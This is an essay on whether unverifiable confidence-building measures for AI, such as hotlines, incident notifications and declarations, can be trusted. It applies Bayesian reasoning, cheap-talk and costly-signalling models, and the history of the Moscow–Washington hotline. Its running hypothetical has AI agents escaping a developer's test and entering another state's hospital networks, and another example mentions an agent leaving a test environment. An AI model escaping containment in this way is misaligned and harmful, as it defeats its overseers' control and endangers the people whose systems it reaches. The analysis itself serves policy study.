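# Can hotlines, advance notices and information exchanges about AI be trusted when they cannot be verified?

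## What are confidence-building measures, and what would it mean to verify one?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step rivals take to reduce fear and misreading of each other without limiting their capabilities. Examples include direct lines between capitals, notices before military exercises and yearly exchanges of data about armed forces. The practice is old, but the term entered diplomacy during the Cold War, as Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963. In 1975, thirty-five states adopted the Helsinki Final Act, which included voluntary measures for exchanging information about major military activities, giving notice of them and letting other states observe them.

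Governments and AI developers are setting up similar channels for AI, including a line for AI incident warnings that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Most of these are unverified channels, in which the receiver has no agreed way to check whether the messages are true or complete. Rival states have kept such channels open for sixty years, although a sceptic would call the messages cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and nobody can check them. Either the states benefit from these channels or they have long been mistaken about their value.

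An arms control treaty that caps each side at 1,000 missiles gives inspectors a number to compare with the missiles in the silos. A hotline or an advance notice of an exercise sets no such limit. Puscas writes in her 2022 framing paper, which has the same title as her later report, that CBMs for AI need not limit a country's development or adoption of the technology. Without a limit to check, each side has to decide whether to believe the other's messages.

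*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Under a confidence-building measure, the only rules are to send the message and to make it honest, so a broader definition fits better. Verification here means checking a statement against evidence that its author does not control.

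Some CBMs do limit what states may do. The Vienna Document of 1999, a European agreement, restricts how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold in three calendar years. Puscas calls these "constraint" measures and notes that states have promoted them less often in multilateral talks than other kinds. CBMs can also include verification. The Stockholm Document of 1986 provided for verifiable measures, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections. Parties leave verification out because they cannot agree on it or could not carry it out.

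Diplomats have also disagreed for decades about how CBMs relate to treaties. A 1986 draft of United Nations guidelines, reproduced by vLex, stated that CBMs must be "neither a substitute nor a pre-condition" for disarmament. The UN Disarmament Commission adopted guidelines in 1988, according to a UN document in the Cyber Policy Portal. The same dispute has arisen in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where some states fear that CBMs will replace a binding treaty and others want them for their own sake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats CBMs as a step towards a broader agreement, with secure lines between American and Chinese officials first, and limits on AI training and the means of verifying them later.

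### Four forms

UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a page of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists direct channels, points of contact, periodic exchanges of information and notices of troop movements. For AI it helps to sort the messages a little differently:

- A hotline is a standing direct line between named offices, meant for use in a crisis. Example: a defence ministry finds AI agents attacking its power grid and calls its counterpart to ask whether the other government launched them.
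- An advance notification is a message sent before an activity that could be mistaken for an attack. Example: a government tells a rival that it will run a large cyber exercise with autonomous agents next week, on its own networks.
- A declaration is a periodic statement of what a party holds or does. Example: each January a state lists its data centres above an agreed size and the companies that train AI models in them.
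- An incident notification is a message that something has already gone wrong on the sender's side. Example: a developer reports that one of its agents has left a test environment and reached outside systems.

Unlike the other three measures, which are messages, a hotline is a channel. It can carry any of the three, and the parties promise only that somebody will answer.

### What a receiver may want to check

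Suppose officials use a hotline to tell a ministry in another country that AI agents have escaped from a test and are inside that country's hospital networks. They say that a company in their own country runs the agents, that the escape was an accident, and that the company has shut down the rest of the agents.

The ministry receiving a message will want to know that it really comes from its stated sender. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, gives reasons to worry that it might not. In March 2022 a fake video showed the Ukrainian president telling his soldiers to surrender, and the workshop's participants expected fakes that could hold a live conversation. The proceedings also raise the possibility that, in a world with three major military powers,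 one might exploit crisis communication between the other two. Still, confirming the sender is the easiest of the receiver's problems, because two governments can exchange cryptographic keys and call-back numbers before a crisis without giving away secrets.

It is harder to check whether the content is true, though the receiver can often do so in part. The ministry can search the hospital networks for the agents. It cannot test the claim that their escape was an accident, because the evidence (the test logs and the instructions the company gave the agents) is on machines in the sender's country. But when a claim is definite, the receiver at least knows what evidence to ask for.

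An omission gives the receiving state no indication of where to look. The sender may, for example, have kept quiet about the agents also being in the water utilities. This problem is worst for declarations. If a state lists ten data centres, an inspector can visit all ten and find every entry correct, but the state may have hidden an eleventh. To rule that out, the inspector has to search the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds the same problem with AI systems in use. Some of the checks it considers would miss large deployments that are not public, such as disinformation farms or systems for cyber attack.

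A month without messages may mean that nothing happened. It may also mean that the sender did not notice an event, that it noticed and decided to hide it, that two of its agencies each left the report to the other, or that it did not think the event counted. The last is a real possibility for AI, since Shoker and colleagues record that the workshop could not settle which model behaviours and misuses would qualify as an "incident". Without an agreed definition, a sender can be within its rights not to report an escaped agent.

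A little arithmetic shows how much depends on a number the receiver does not have. Let *p* be the chance that a reportable incident happens in a given month, and *r* the chance that the sender reports it if it does. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that there was an incident in a month without a report is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose the receiver initially puts the chance of an incident in a given month, *p*, at 10%. If the sender reports nine incidents in ten, a month without a report lowers that estimate to about 1%. If the sender reports two in ten, the estimate falls only to about 8%, and the receiver has learned almost nothing. The reporting rate, *r*, is the share of incidents the sender detects multiplied by the share of those it reports. An honest government that detects one incident in five therefore has an *r* of 20%, the same as a government that detects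 every incident but reports only one in five.

The receiver cannot work out *r* from the reports that reach it, because they omit incidents it would need to count. Later exposure, the discovery after the event that a message was false or that a party failed to report, fills only some of the gaps, and does so late.

### Who talks to whom

How serious this is depends on who the sender and receiver are. When one state writes to another, the receiver has no legal authority over the sender, but it can test some statements without the sender's help by using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means.

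By contrast, a government can pass a law, demand documents and send inspectors to check what its own frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) report to it. If the reports stay unverified, the government has not used those powers, or lacks people who would understand what they found.

No such authority exists between developers, who compete for the same customers. Participants in the 2023 workshop were fairly unconcerned about this. Shoker and colleagues suggest that laboratories could share some incidents through existing professional ties, perhaps just in an informal meeting, while wider schemes might need a body to collect the reports. Other industries use anonymised data, non-disclosure agreements, trusted third parties and security audits. Of these, only audits do much to check whether a report is true. The others make reporting safer, which still helps because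 a company that doesn't fear being penalised for candour has less reason to hide incidents.

In the fourth arrangement, a relay, a developer reports to its government, which passes the report on to a rival government. Any warning between Washington and Beijing about an accident inside a company would probably have to travel this way. Either step can fail. If the developer reports 70% of its incidents and the government forwards 70% of those reports, the rival government learns of about half the incidents. The government can also edit or delay a report, or unknowingly pass on false information from the developer. The receiver must then judge the reliability of both, though it deals directly only with the government. The workshop's participants saw a version of this problem in that policymakers may struggle to give assurances abroad if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own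 borders.

### What the workshop, UNIDIR and the EU consortium propose

The 2023 workshop brought together people from AI laboratories, government, universities and civil society, and its proceedings have co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They list six groups of measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT:

- crisis hotlines
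- incident sharing
- transparency reports, model cards and system cards, which document a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of tests
- provenance records and watermarks, which mark content as made by AI
- joint red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and table-top exercises
- shared datasets and evaluations

The list contains ideas rather than results, and Shoker and colleagues acknowledge its weak points. Hotlines can go unanswered. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. Some watermarks can be removed by saving an image as a JPEG. Outsiders often cannot reproduce the results in system cards, because they have no access to the model or because the card describes a base model and the public gets a modified version. Adversaries may also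 have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Shoker and colleagues propose backing up the cards with joint red teaming, so that the reader of a claim helps test it. This is a step towards real verification, although the developer still decides which model is tested. The proceedings wrongly count the Biological Weapons Convention among agreements with third-party verification. The convention has no inspectorate, and its members file yearly forms about themselves.

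Puscas's report for UNIDIR sorts CBMs into actions to take (transparency and cooperation) and actions to avoid (constraints). It offers states ten possible measures for AI, none of which is an inspection or a hotline. In May 2024, delegates from all of the UN's regional groups scored the measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for impact. The most acceptable was a public commitment to write a national AI strategy, at 3.7, and the least acceptable was the creation of a UN expert group on CBMs for AI, at 2.5. Funding training in the legal review of AI weapons was also more acceptable (3.3) than publishing how states carry out their own reviews (3.0). The survey was small and Puscas calls it illustrative, but the pattern is not encouraging for anyone who wants checks.

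On verification, Puscas mostly describes existing practice. In the cyber domain, where outsiders can hardly observe capabilities, she calls self-reporting the cornerstone of the multilateral process. She also notes that few states file their forms consistently under the Biological Weapons Convention, and that some file incorrect ones without intending to break the treaty, because they ran short of time or their agencies failed to coordinate. Her framing paper links these problems to CBMs being voluntary, which makes them harder to verify but sometimes easier to join.

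The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European think tanks, published the most relaxed view of the three. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) separates capability-based measures, such as data exchange and verification agreements, from behaviour-based ones, such as crisis hotlines and structured dialogues. She favours the second group because AI makes the first difficult. She holds that verification is "not a strictly necessary component" of a robust framework and that information exchanges can achieve the desired outcomes without it. She may be right, but she places verification outside the scope of her paper, so the claim is largely unsupported, and a party that means to deceive can also attend a structured dialogue. She does recommend an oversight body that might one day arrange third-party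 audits and model testing, but she thinks a body for expertise and advice is likelier in the short term.

### Why AI is awkward

Verification is difficult partly because software is easy to copy and hide. Satellites can photograph a tank division or a data centre, but they cannot show what the data centre is computing, and a finished model fits on a few disks. Romansky notes that the presence, maturity and purpose of an AI system are hard to assess even when it is built into a physical machine. Governments have therefore concentrated on hardware, above all on chips. Shoker and colleagues doubt that this is enough to prevent misuse, since better algorithms, cheap modification of existing models, openly available models and ordinary paid access all let people do more without buying chips.

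Private companies also hold the facts. A government knows how many missiles it has because it ordered them, but it may learn what a company's AI model can do from the company or from press reports. The company doesn't always know either, because new capabilities often turn up only after training, when testers look for them. A developer's honest report can therefore be wrong.

The details that would prove a claim are often the ones the sender most wants to keep secret. To show that an escape was an accident, a developer might have to hand over logs that reveal its training methods, its customers' data and the security flaw that let the agent out. Companies can publish system cards because a card describes a model without giving access to it or enough research detail to rebuild it, but for much the same reason readers cannot check the card. Scher and Thiergart accept that many of the ideal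 technical solutions are not yet feasible, and argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. However, a state that has agreed only to a hotline has not agreed to give that access.

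## Why would a rival believe a message it cannot check?

A message that the receiver cannot check is still evidence if honest senders would send it much more often than liars would. The receiver can partly calculate whether that evidence is strong enough to act on, as the case of the AI agents in the hospital network shows.

### The hospital case in numbers

State B finds an AI agent from state A inside its hospital network. Before hearing from A, officials in B put the chance of an accident at 0.6 and the chance of an attack at 0.4. Then A's government calls on the hotline and says the intrusion was an accident.

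If it really was an accident, A sends this message with probability 0.9. (The figure is not 1 because A may not know yet what happened, or its lawyers may still be arguing over the wording.) If it was an attack, A sends the same message with probability *x*. By Bayes' rule, B's new belief that it was an accident is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4*x*) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.4*x*).

B now has to hold back or retaliate. Suppose B loses 3 if it holds back after an attack, 1 if it retaliates after an accident, and nothing if it decides correctly. If B assigns probability *b* to an accident, its expected loss is 3(1 − *b*) from holding back and *b* from retaliating, so it holds back only if *b* exceeds 0.75. At its original 0.6 it would retaliate. The message changes that only if *x* is below 0.45, which means an honest A must be more than twice as likely as an attacking A to claim an accident.

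| Chance that an attacker claims an accident (*x*) | B's belief after the message | What B does after the message | B's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Holds back | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | Holds back | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | Either (the costs are equal) | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | Retaliates | 0.60 |

The last column also covers the cases in which A sends no message and B retaliates. Without a hotline, B's average loss would be 0.60. At *x* = 0.9, attackers claim an accident as often as honest states do, so the message carries no information and B's belief stays at 0.6. At *x* = 0.2, one attacker in five still lies, but the hotline halves B's average loss, so a channel can be worth having even if some of the messages on it are lies.

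The result depends heavily on how likely B thought an accident was before it received the message. If B had put the chance at only 0.3, *x* would have to be below about 0.13 for the message to change its decision. This is unfortunate, because governments mostly want hotlines to rivals they distrust. If B instead thought retaliating by mistake was as bad as holding back by mistake, it would have held back without any message from A.

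Some parts of the same call also deserve more belief than others. A has a motive to say "it was an accident" whether or not it attacked, because either way it wants B to hold back. But if A tells B to look for more agents in B's water utilities, B can take that advice seriously even if it thinks A's officials are liars. An attacker that wanted to keep its agents there would not reveal them, and searching the utilities takes little effort.

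### What keeps attackers from lying

If an attacker loses nothing by lying and B acts on what it hears, every attacker will claim an accident, so *x* rises to 1 and B has no reason to listen. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) modelled rival states that could exchange only messages requiring no sacrifice from the sender. They claim that the result supports offensive realism, the theory that states must assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, object that the model leaves out every message that does require a sacrifice.

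One such cost comes from later exposure. Say that an attacker gains *G* by lying and keeps the gain even if the truth comes out. The truth comes out with probability *q*, and the attacker then loses *R*, perhaps because B retaliates after all, stops believing A's messages, or persuades other states to impose sanctions. Lying pays if

*G* > *q* × *R*.

With *G* = 10 and *R* = 40, lying is no longer worthwhile once *q* passes 0.25. So B may have good reason to believe a message it cannot check today if somebody is fairly likely to find out the truth next year.

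This also explains where *x* comes from. B does not know how much a particular attacker would gain by lying. Suppose B thinks *G* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20, and *R* is still 40. The share of attackers that lie is then 1 − 2*q*, which drops below 0.45 once *q* is above 0.275. The hotline therefore becomes useful to B when the chance of exposure is a little better than one in four, although nearly half of attackers would still lie at that point.

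But A acts on its own estimate of *q*, not the true figure. If B has a secret method of tracing AI agents to their operators, it will catch lies but not deter them, because A does not know about it. Delay also weakens deterrence. If A's leaders expect the truth to take ten years to emerge, and care half as much about a loss that far away, *R* is effectively 20 and *q* has to reach 0.5. If *G* is larger than *R*, even certain exposure will not stop the lie. One way to raise *q* is to offer whistleblowers bounties worldwide, as Brundage proposes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*.

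### Does a reputation for honesty exist?

Much of *R* may consist of lost trust. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarises the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that a state's need to keep its reputation in bargaining makes its threats more credible, even when it makes them in private and loses nothing directly by making them. In her account, a state caught bluffing loses the use of diplomacy for a while. States therefore often admit that they will not fight over a small issue, so that others believe them on a large one.

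The same reasoning applies to incident reports. If A gains 2 each time B believes an honest warning, and A expects to send twenty more, then A loses 40 if B stops trusting it, which is the figure for *R* used above. If A expects to send only one warning in the next ten years, it loses 2, and reputation hardly matters. This seems a good reason to use an incident channel for minor, routine reports as well as emergencies.

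Some political scientists doubt that governments judge each other by past behaviour. In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer used crises before the First World War to test deterrence theory against social psychology, and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that people attribute a rival's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge the other side by its present power and interests and give little weight to its record.

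Both arguments are about reputations for resolve, or willingness to fight, and apply only partly to honesty. If Mercer is right, B will assume that A tells the truth only when a lie would be caught, and that A lies because it is a liar. A could then damage its reputation with B but hardly improve it. If Press is right, B's officials will ask whether A had the means and a motive to attack B's hospitals. The answer affects their starting belief of 0.6, but A would gain little from a clean record.

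The evidence since then mostly supports the view that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in War on the Rocks, list several findings against the sceptics. States that keep their alliance commitments find partners more easily and on better terms than states that break them. Governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges afterwards. Other researchers have found reputation effects in sovereign debt markets and in sanctions, and there is evidence of reputations for honesty in particular. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review article in *World Politics*, describes recent books as a step toward consensus that reputation matters under certain conditions, which scholars are still working out.

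One of those conditions is continuity. In Sartori's working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016), states acquire no reputation that influences later challengers if their willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. A moderate chance of change has the opposite effect, because a state that may be weaker next time has a reason to build a reputation now. A reputation for honesty could work similarly. If every new government in A replaces the officials who run the hotline and has its own views on candour, B learns little from ten years of truthful calls.

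### How much detail can a biased sender convey?

So far A's message has been a plain claim that something was an accident. Most incident reports also have to say how bad the incident was, and here a sender may be inclined to shade the truth without wanting to deceive the receiver completely. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a sender can say. The sender in their model knows a number and the receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the number lies in, and that the intervals get fewer and coarser as the two sides' interests diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired it in a *Corrigendum*; the theorem itself was correct.)

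Their best-known example assumes that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the receiver's action and the action that side wants. Let the number be the severity of an AI incident, with 0 for harmless and 1 for a catastrophe. B wants to match its response to the severity. A always wants a response that is milder by an amount *d*, because a strong response means sanctions, or an inquiry into its companies. *N* grades of severity are possible only if

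2*N*(*N* − 1)*d* < 1.

A can use up to seven grades when *d* = 0.01, three when *d* = 0.05, and two when *d* = 0.1. Once *d* reaches 0.25, A can use only one, so its reports convey no information.

Suppose *d* is 0.1 and A reports severity on a scale of 0 to 1. If B took the figures literally, A would subtract 0.1 from each of them. B would learn to add 0.1 back, A would subtract more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. With two grades, "minor" for anything up to 0.7 and "serious" for anything above, A has no reason to misreport. B responds to "minor" at 0.35, the average of that range, and to "serious" at 0.85. If an incident has a severity of 0.8, A would like a response of 0.7. Reporting it honestly as "serious" brings a response of 0.85, which is closer to 0.7 than the 0.35 that "minor" would bring. A can only understate the severity by dropping a whole grade, which would lower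 B's response too far.

For AI incident channels, this suggests a scale of two or three grades, each with a definition that both sides have agreed on. A ten-point scale would probably be no more informative unless the two governments want nearly the same response. B should also read "minor" as covering everything short of the really bad cases. The model is less help in choosing the scale, because it assumes that A knows the exact severity and that both sides know *d*. It also has another equilibrium in which B ignores everything A says, and it does not rule out two hostile governments ending up there.

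### Costly signals

A sender can also back up its words with actions. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a state to make its intentions credible. It can tie its hands, by creating a penalty it will suffer only if it breaks its word, or sink costs, by spending something now that it will not get back. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more: installment costs, which a state will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover if it keeps its word.

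In the hospital case, A's president could tie her hands by promising on television that an independent inquiry will find no order to attack. A could sink costs by paying at once to rebuild the hospital's network, or take on installment costs by paying for its protection every year. It could also take on a reducible cost by depositing money with a neutral bank, to be returned if an inquiry confirms the accident.

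An honest A gets its deposit back, while an attacker may lose it. This difference matters because, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a signal is credible if it is expensive for a dishonest sender, even if an honest one pays nothing. Honest and dishonest senders both pay sunk costs. If the hospital's network costs 8, an attacker that gains 10 from the lie will pay for it too and still come out 2 ahead. A price of 12 would deter that attacker, but an honest A would pay it only if being believed was worth more than 12 to it.

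If A stands to lose a deposit *E* on exposure as well as *R*, it gains from lying only if *G* > *q*(*R* + *E*). With *G* = 10, *R* = 40 and a 10% chance of exposure, a deposit of more than 60 is enough to deter the lie. If *q* is zero, neither a deposit nor the president's promise deters lying, because tied hands and reducible costs only increase what a liar loses on exposure. Sunk costs can deter lying even without exposure, but an attacker with enough to gain may still accept them.

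*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, describes a case in which someone other than the sender bears the cost. In its model, leaders with cooperative aims can reveal them just by announcing them, provided that businesses under strong competition then make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. An admission that a company in A lost control of its agents could have a similar effect if customers leave the company and its share price falls. A false confession would then hurt one of A's own firms, although a government set on attacking might consider that a minor loss.

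Experiments give the theory some support. In Quek's experiments, three of the four kinds of cost made no difference to credibility when low and a large difference when high. The fourth, reducible costs, helped even when low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals changed how these politicians judged another state's resolve. This is better evidence than a survey of students would be, but it concerns threats, whereas a state reporting an accident is trying to reassure.

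Yoder argues that reassurances are systematically harder to make credible than threats. A leader who backs down from a public threat looks weak to voters, who may punish her for it. Voters, especially hawkish ones, are less likely to mind if she breaks a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which participants penalised leaders less for broken assurances than for broken threats, or not at all, though a 2025 survey experiment by Takei found the opposite. Allies might punish the lie instead, but only if they disapprove of it and the state that lied needs them. The usual reassuring gestures, such as cutting forces or accepting an arms control agreement that favours the other side, also leave an honest state more exposed. Honest states therefore hesitate to make them, so a dishonest state can more easily pass as honest with a weaker gesture.

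Shifts in power make a rival's intentions harder to judge, because a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well until it is strong. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could not tell from China's cooperation whether its aims were hostile, because a hostile China would have cooperated too.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case of this problem, in which the United States alone has very powerful AI and wants to convince rivals that it would not use it to destroy them as independent states. Private assurances, they write, are a standard example of cheap talk. Sunk costs would not convince rivals either, because an aggressive America would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, and so would accept any cost that a restrained one accepted. In the terms used above, *G* is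 so large that hardly any *R* can match it, and a country that dominates the world may not fear exposure. They add that a government that is sincere today may be replaced, or may change its mind once it has the power.

They still see some hope for reassurance, because a rival that doubts whether such dominance is possible, or whether Washington would abuse it, needs only enough reassurance to stay below the point at which it would go to war. B's threshold of 0.75 follows the same reasoning. They consider diplomatic statements noisy evidence that still has some value, particularly when officials repeat them over years.

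A report about the hospital is also easier to believe than a promise about the future. The events it describes have already happened, so evidence of them exists and may come out. Nobody can expose a false promise until the government breaks it or its plans leak, and by then, in Patell and Guest's scenario, it may be too late to respond.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tied hands include national policy statements on AI and public commitments to test models. Licensing rules and testing facilities are examples of sunk costs, and accounting for the AI chips in data centres is an installment cost. Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, presumably because the models' later benefits offset it.

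The classification is useful, but a liar could send several of the example signals with little difficulty. A public commitment to test models binds whoever makes it only if someone can tell whether the tests took place and will penalize a failure to run them. Companies can also rewrite commitments they set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Chip accounting is more promising, but mainly because it produces records that others could inspect, which makes it closer to verification than to signalling. CSET warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, that some signals are unintended, and that openness for the sake of signalling can conflict with privacy and security.

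### Starting small

A series of small gestures may be safe enough for an honest state when one large gesture is too risky. Andrew Kydd developed this idea in a model of reassurance that Yoder and Haynes describe and test. In the model, two states interact twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it.

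The first meeting has lower stakes than the second. It reveals whether a state is benign or hostile only if those stakes are low enough for a benign state to risk cooperating, but high enough that a hostile state will not cooperate just to win trust and exploit it later. Kydd proved that there is always a range of stakes that meets both conditions.

Let *t* be the probability each side assigns to the other being benign, and suppose it is below one half. With these payoffs, the first meeting separates the two kinds of state if its stakes, as a fraction of the second's, lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). This range is 0.40 to 0.67 when *t* = 0.2, and 0.20 to 0.25 when *t* = 0.1. A solution exists even when there is very little trust, but the range is then much narrower, and real governments cannot measure stakes that finely.

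Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Cooperation worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the model. Many pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate, and low initial trust made reassurance substantially harder. The sizes of these effects may not carry over from laboratory subjects to foreign ministries, but it would be surprising if two nuclear powers found it easier to reassure each other.

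An incident channel should therefore begin with reports that are somewhat embarrassing. A could tell B about an agent that got into a university's computers and did little harm. Reporting a trivial fault would not show good faith, because a hostile A would report it too. Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe did more to persuade American leaders than his speeches could. For AI, Brundage similarly proposes that rivals take turns sharing information and share more as trust grows.

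### Signals and indices

B can look for evidence beyond what A chooses to tell it. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal gets its meaning from convention, as words do, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest person. An index is a statement or act that the observer believes is tied to the sender's real capabilities or intentions, so it carries evidence in itself.

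B's engineers can look for indices in the hospital network. They can check whether the agents copied patient records or interfered with ventilators, or just searched for computing power. They can also check whether the agents hid their tracks and whether similar agents turned up in A's own hospitals. If the agents behaved in a way that is four times as likely after an accident as after an attack, B's belief in an accident should rise from 0.6 to 0.86, even if A never calls.

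A's message can make indices more useful by telling B what to look for. If A's officials say that the company will shut down the agents at noon and the agents stop at noon, B knows that the officials have some control over the agents or are in touch with someone who does, but not who sent the agents in. Jervis also warned that a deceiver can manipulate an index once it knows that others rely on that index. For example, an attacker that knows B's engineers treat clumsy behaviour as a sign of an accident can build clumsy agents.

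### When silence counts against the sender

A might also offer proof, such as logs that B's experts can authenticate. Economists treat this as a separate problem from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models of verifiable disclosure to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, and explains that these models assume a sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

Under that assumption, withholding does not work for long. Suppose an incident is equally likely to have any severity from 1 to 10, A has logs that prove the figure, and A wants B to think it was mild. If A keeps quiet, B's first guess is the average, 5.5, so A would publish the logs of any incident rated 5 or below. B knows this and takes silence to mean 6 to 10, with an average of 8. Now A would publish for 6 and 7 as well, which leaves 8 to 10 and an average of 9. The reasoning continues until silence can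 only mean a 10, so B learns the severity even though nobody forced A to disclose it.

The argument fails if A might have nothing to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose severity is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and there is a 20% chance that A has no logs and cannot prove it. B can no longer assume that A is hiding something when it stays silent, because A may have no logs. In equilibrium, A publishes any logs it has for incidents up to a severity of about 0.69 and withholds them for the worst 31%. B also estimates the severity at about 0.69 when A is silent, so withholding the logs of a worse incident makes it seem less severe than it was.

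AI incidents fit Dye's model better than Grossman's and Milgrom's, since a developer may have no record of an escape, and even an honest developer may withhold its logs to protect secrets. Dye's result even gives developers a motive not to keep records, because having none is a good excuse only if it is common. If A's government required its developers to log what their agents do, and the chance of having no logs fell from 20% to 10%, the share of incidents that A could gain by hiding would fall only from 31% to 24%.

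## What have hotlines done in real crises?

The best-known hotline, between Moscow and Washington, grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when official messages typically took six hours to arrive. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word letter in which Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first offered a settlement, and a tougher letter arrived before President Kennedy's staff had drafted a reply. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), Kennedy's advisers had to make decisions by guessing at Moscow's intentions from contradictory letters. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and it went into operation on 30 August 1963.

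Messages were slow, and some had also been lies. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately assured the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, that Moscow would put no offensive missiles in Cuba. In early October Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages between the Kennedys and Khrushchev, gave a similar assurance. Moscow had apparently told neither man about the missiles, so they may have been sincere. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. After that, the Kennedys had little use for Bolshakov, and Moscow called him home.

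A hotline would have delivered these assurances faster, but it would not have made them true. Still, private messages also helped end the crisis. On 27 October Robert Kennedy promised Dobrynin that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, and they were gone by the end of April 1963.

### How the line works

The "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow has always carried written messages rather than speech. Leaders write in their own language and staff at the receiving end translate, which gives both sides time to think and avoids misunderstandings over tone. The line began with teleprinters, moved to fax machines in the 1980s, and has been a computer link since 2008. The American end is at the Pentagon, where each eight-hour shift in the late 1980s had a non-commissioned officer to look after the equipment and an officer fluent in Russian to translate. Both sides tested the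 line every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare or a first-aid manual, avoiding Winnie the Pooh in case the bear offended Moscow, and the Soviets sent passages from Chekhov.

The original line used a one-time pad to keep messages secret. Each government delivered tapes of random characters through its embassy, and the machines used each stretch of tape for only one message, scrambling it at one end and unscrambling it at the other. An outsider who tapped into the cable without the tape could only have sent gibberish. This method also meant that neither government had to show the other its best ciphers.

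The tapes proved which machine had sent a message, but not who was present when it was sent. When the Soviets first used the line in earnest, in June 1967, they asked more than once when President Johnson would be there in person, according to the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, Alexei Kosygin, and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message used that form, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

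According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 1963 hotline agreement mainly requires each government to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Neither duty requires a leader to answer or to tell the truth.

### The Six-Day War

Kosygin sent the first substantive message at 7:59 a.m. Washington time on 5 June 1967, within hours of war breaking out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Moscow supported Egypt and Syria, and Washington supported Israel. The two leaders exchanged twenty messages during the war. This is the best-documented use of the line because the texts are now public.

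Officials remember the exchange of 8 June most fondly. Israeli forces had attacked the *Liberty*, an American naval ship off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers had launched aircraft in response. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the aircraft's "sole purpose" was to investigate. Kosygin replied about an hour later that he had passed the message to Egypt's President Nasser. Thompson thought Johnson's message had made a big impression on the Russians.

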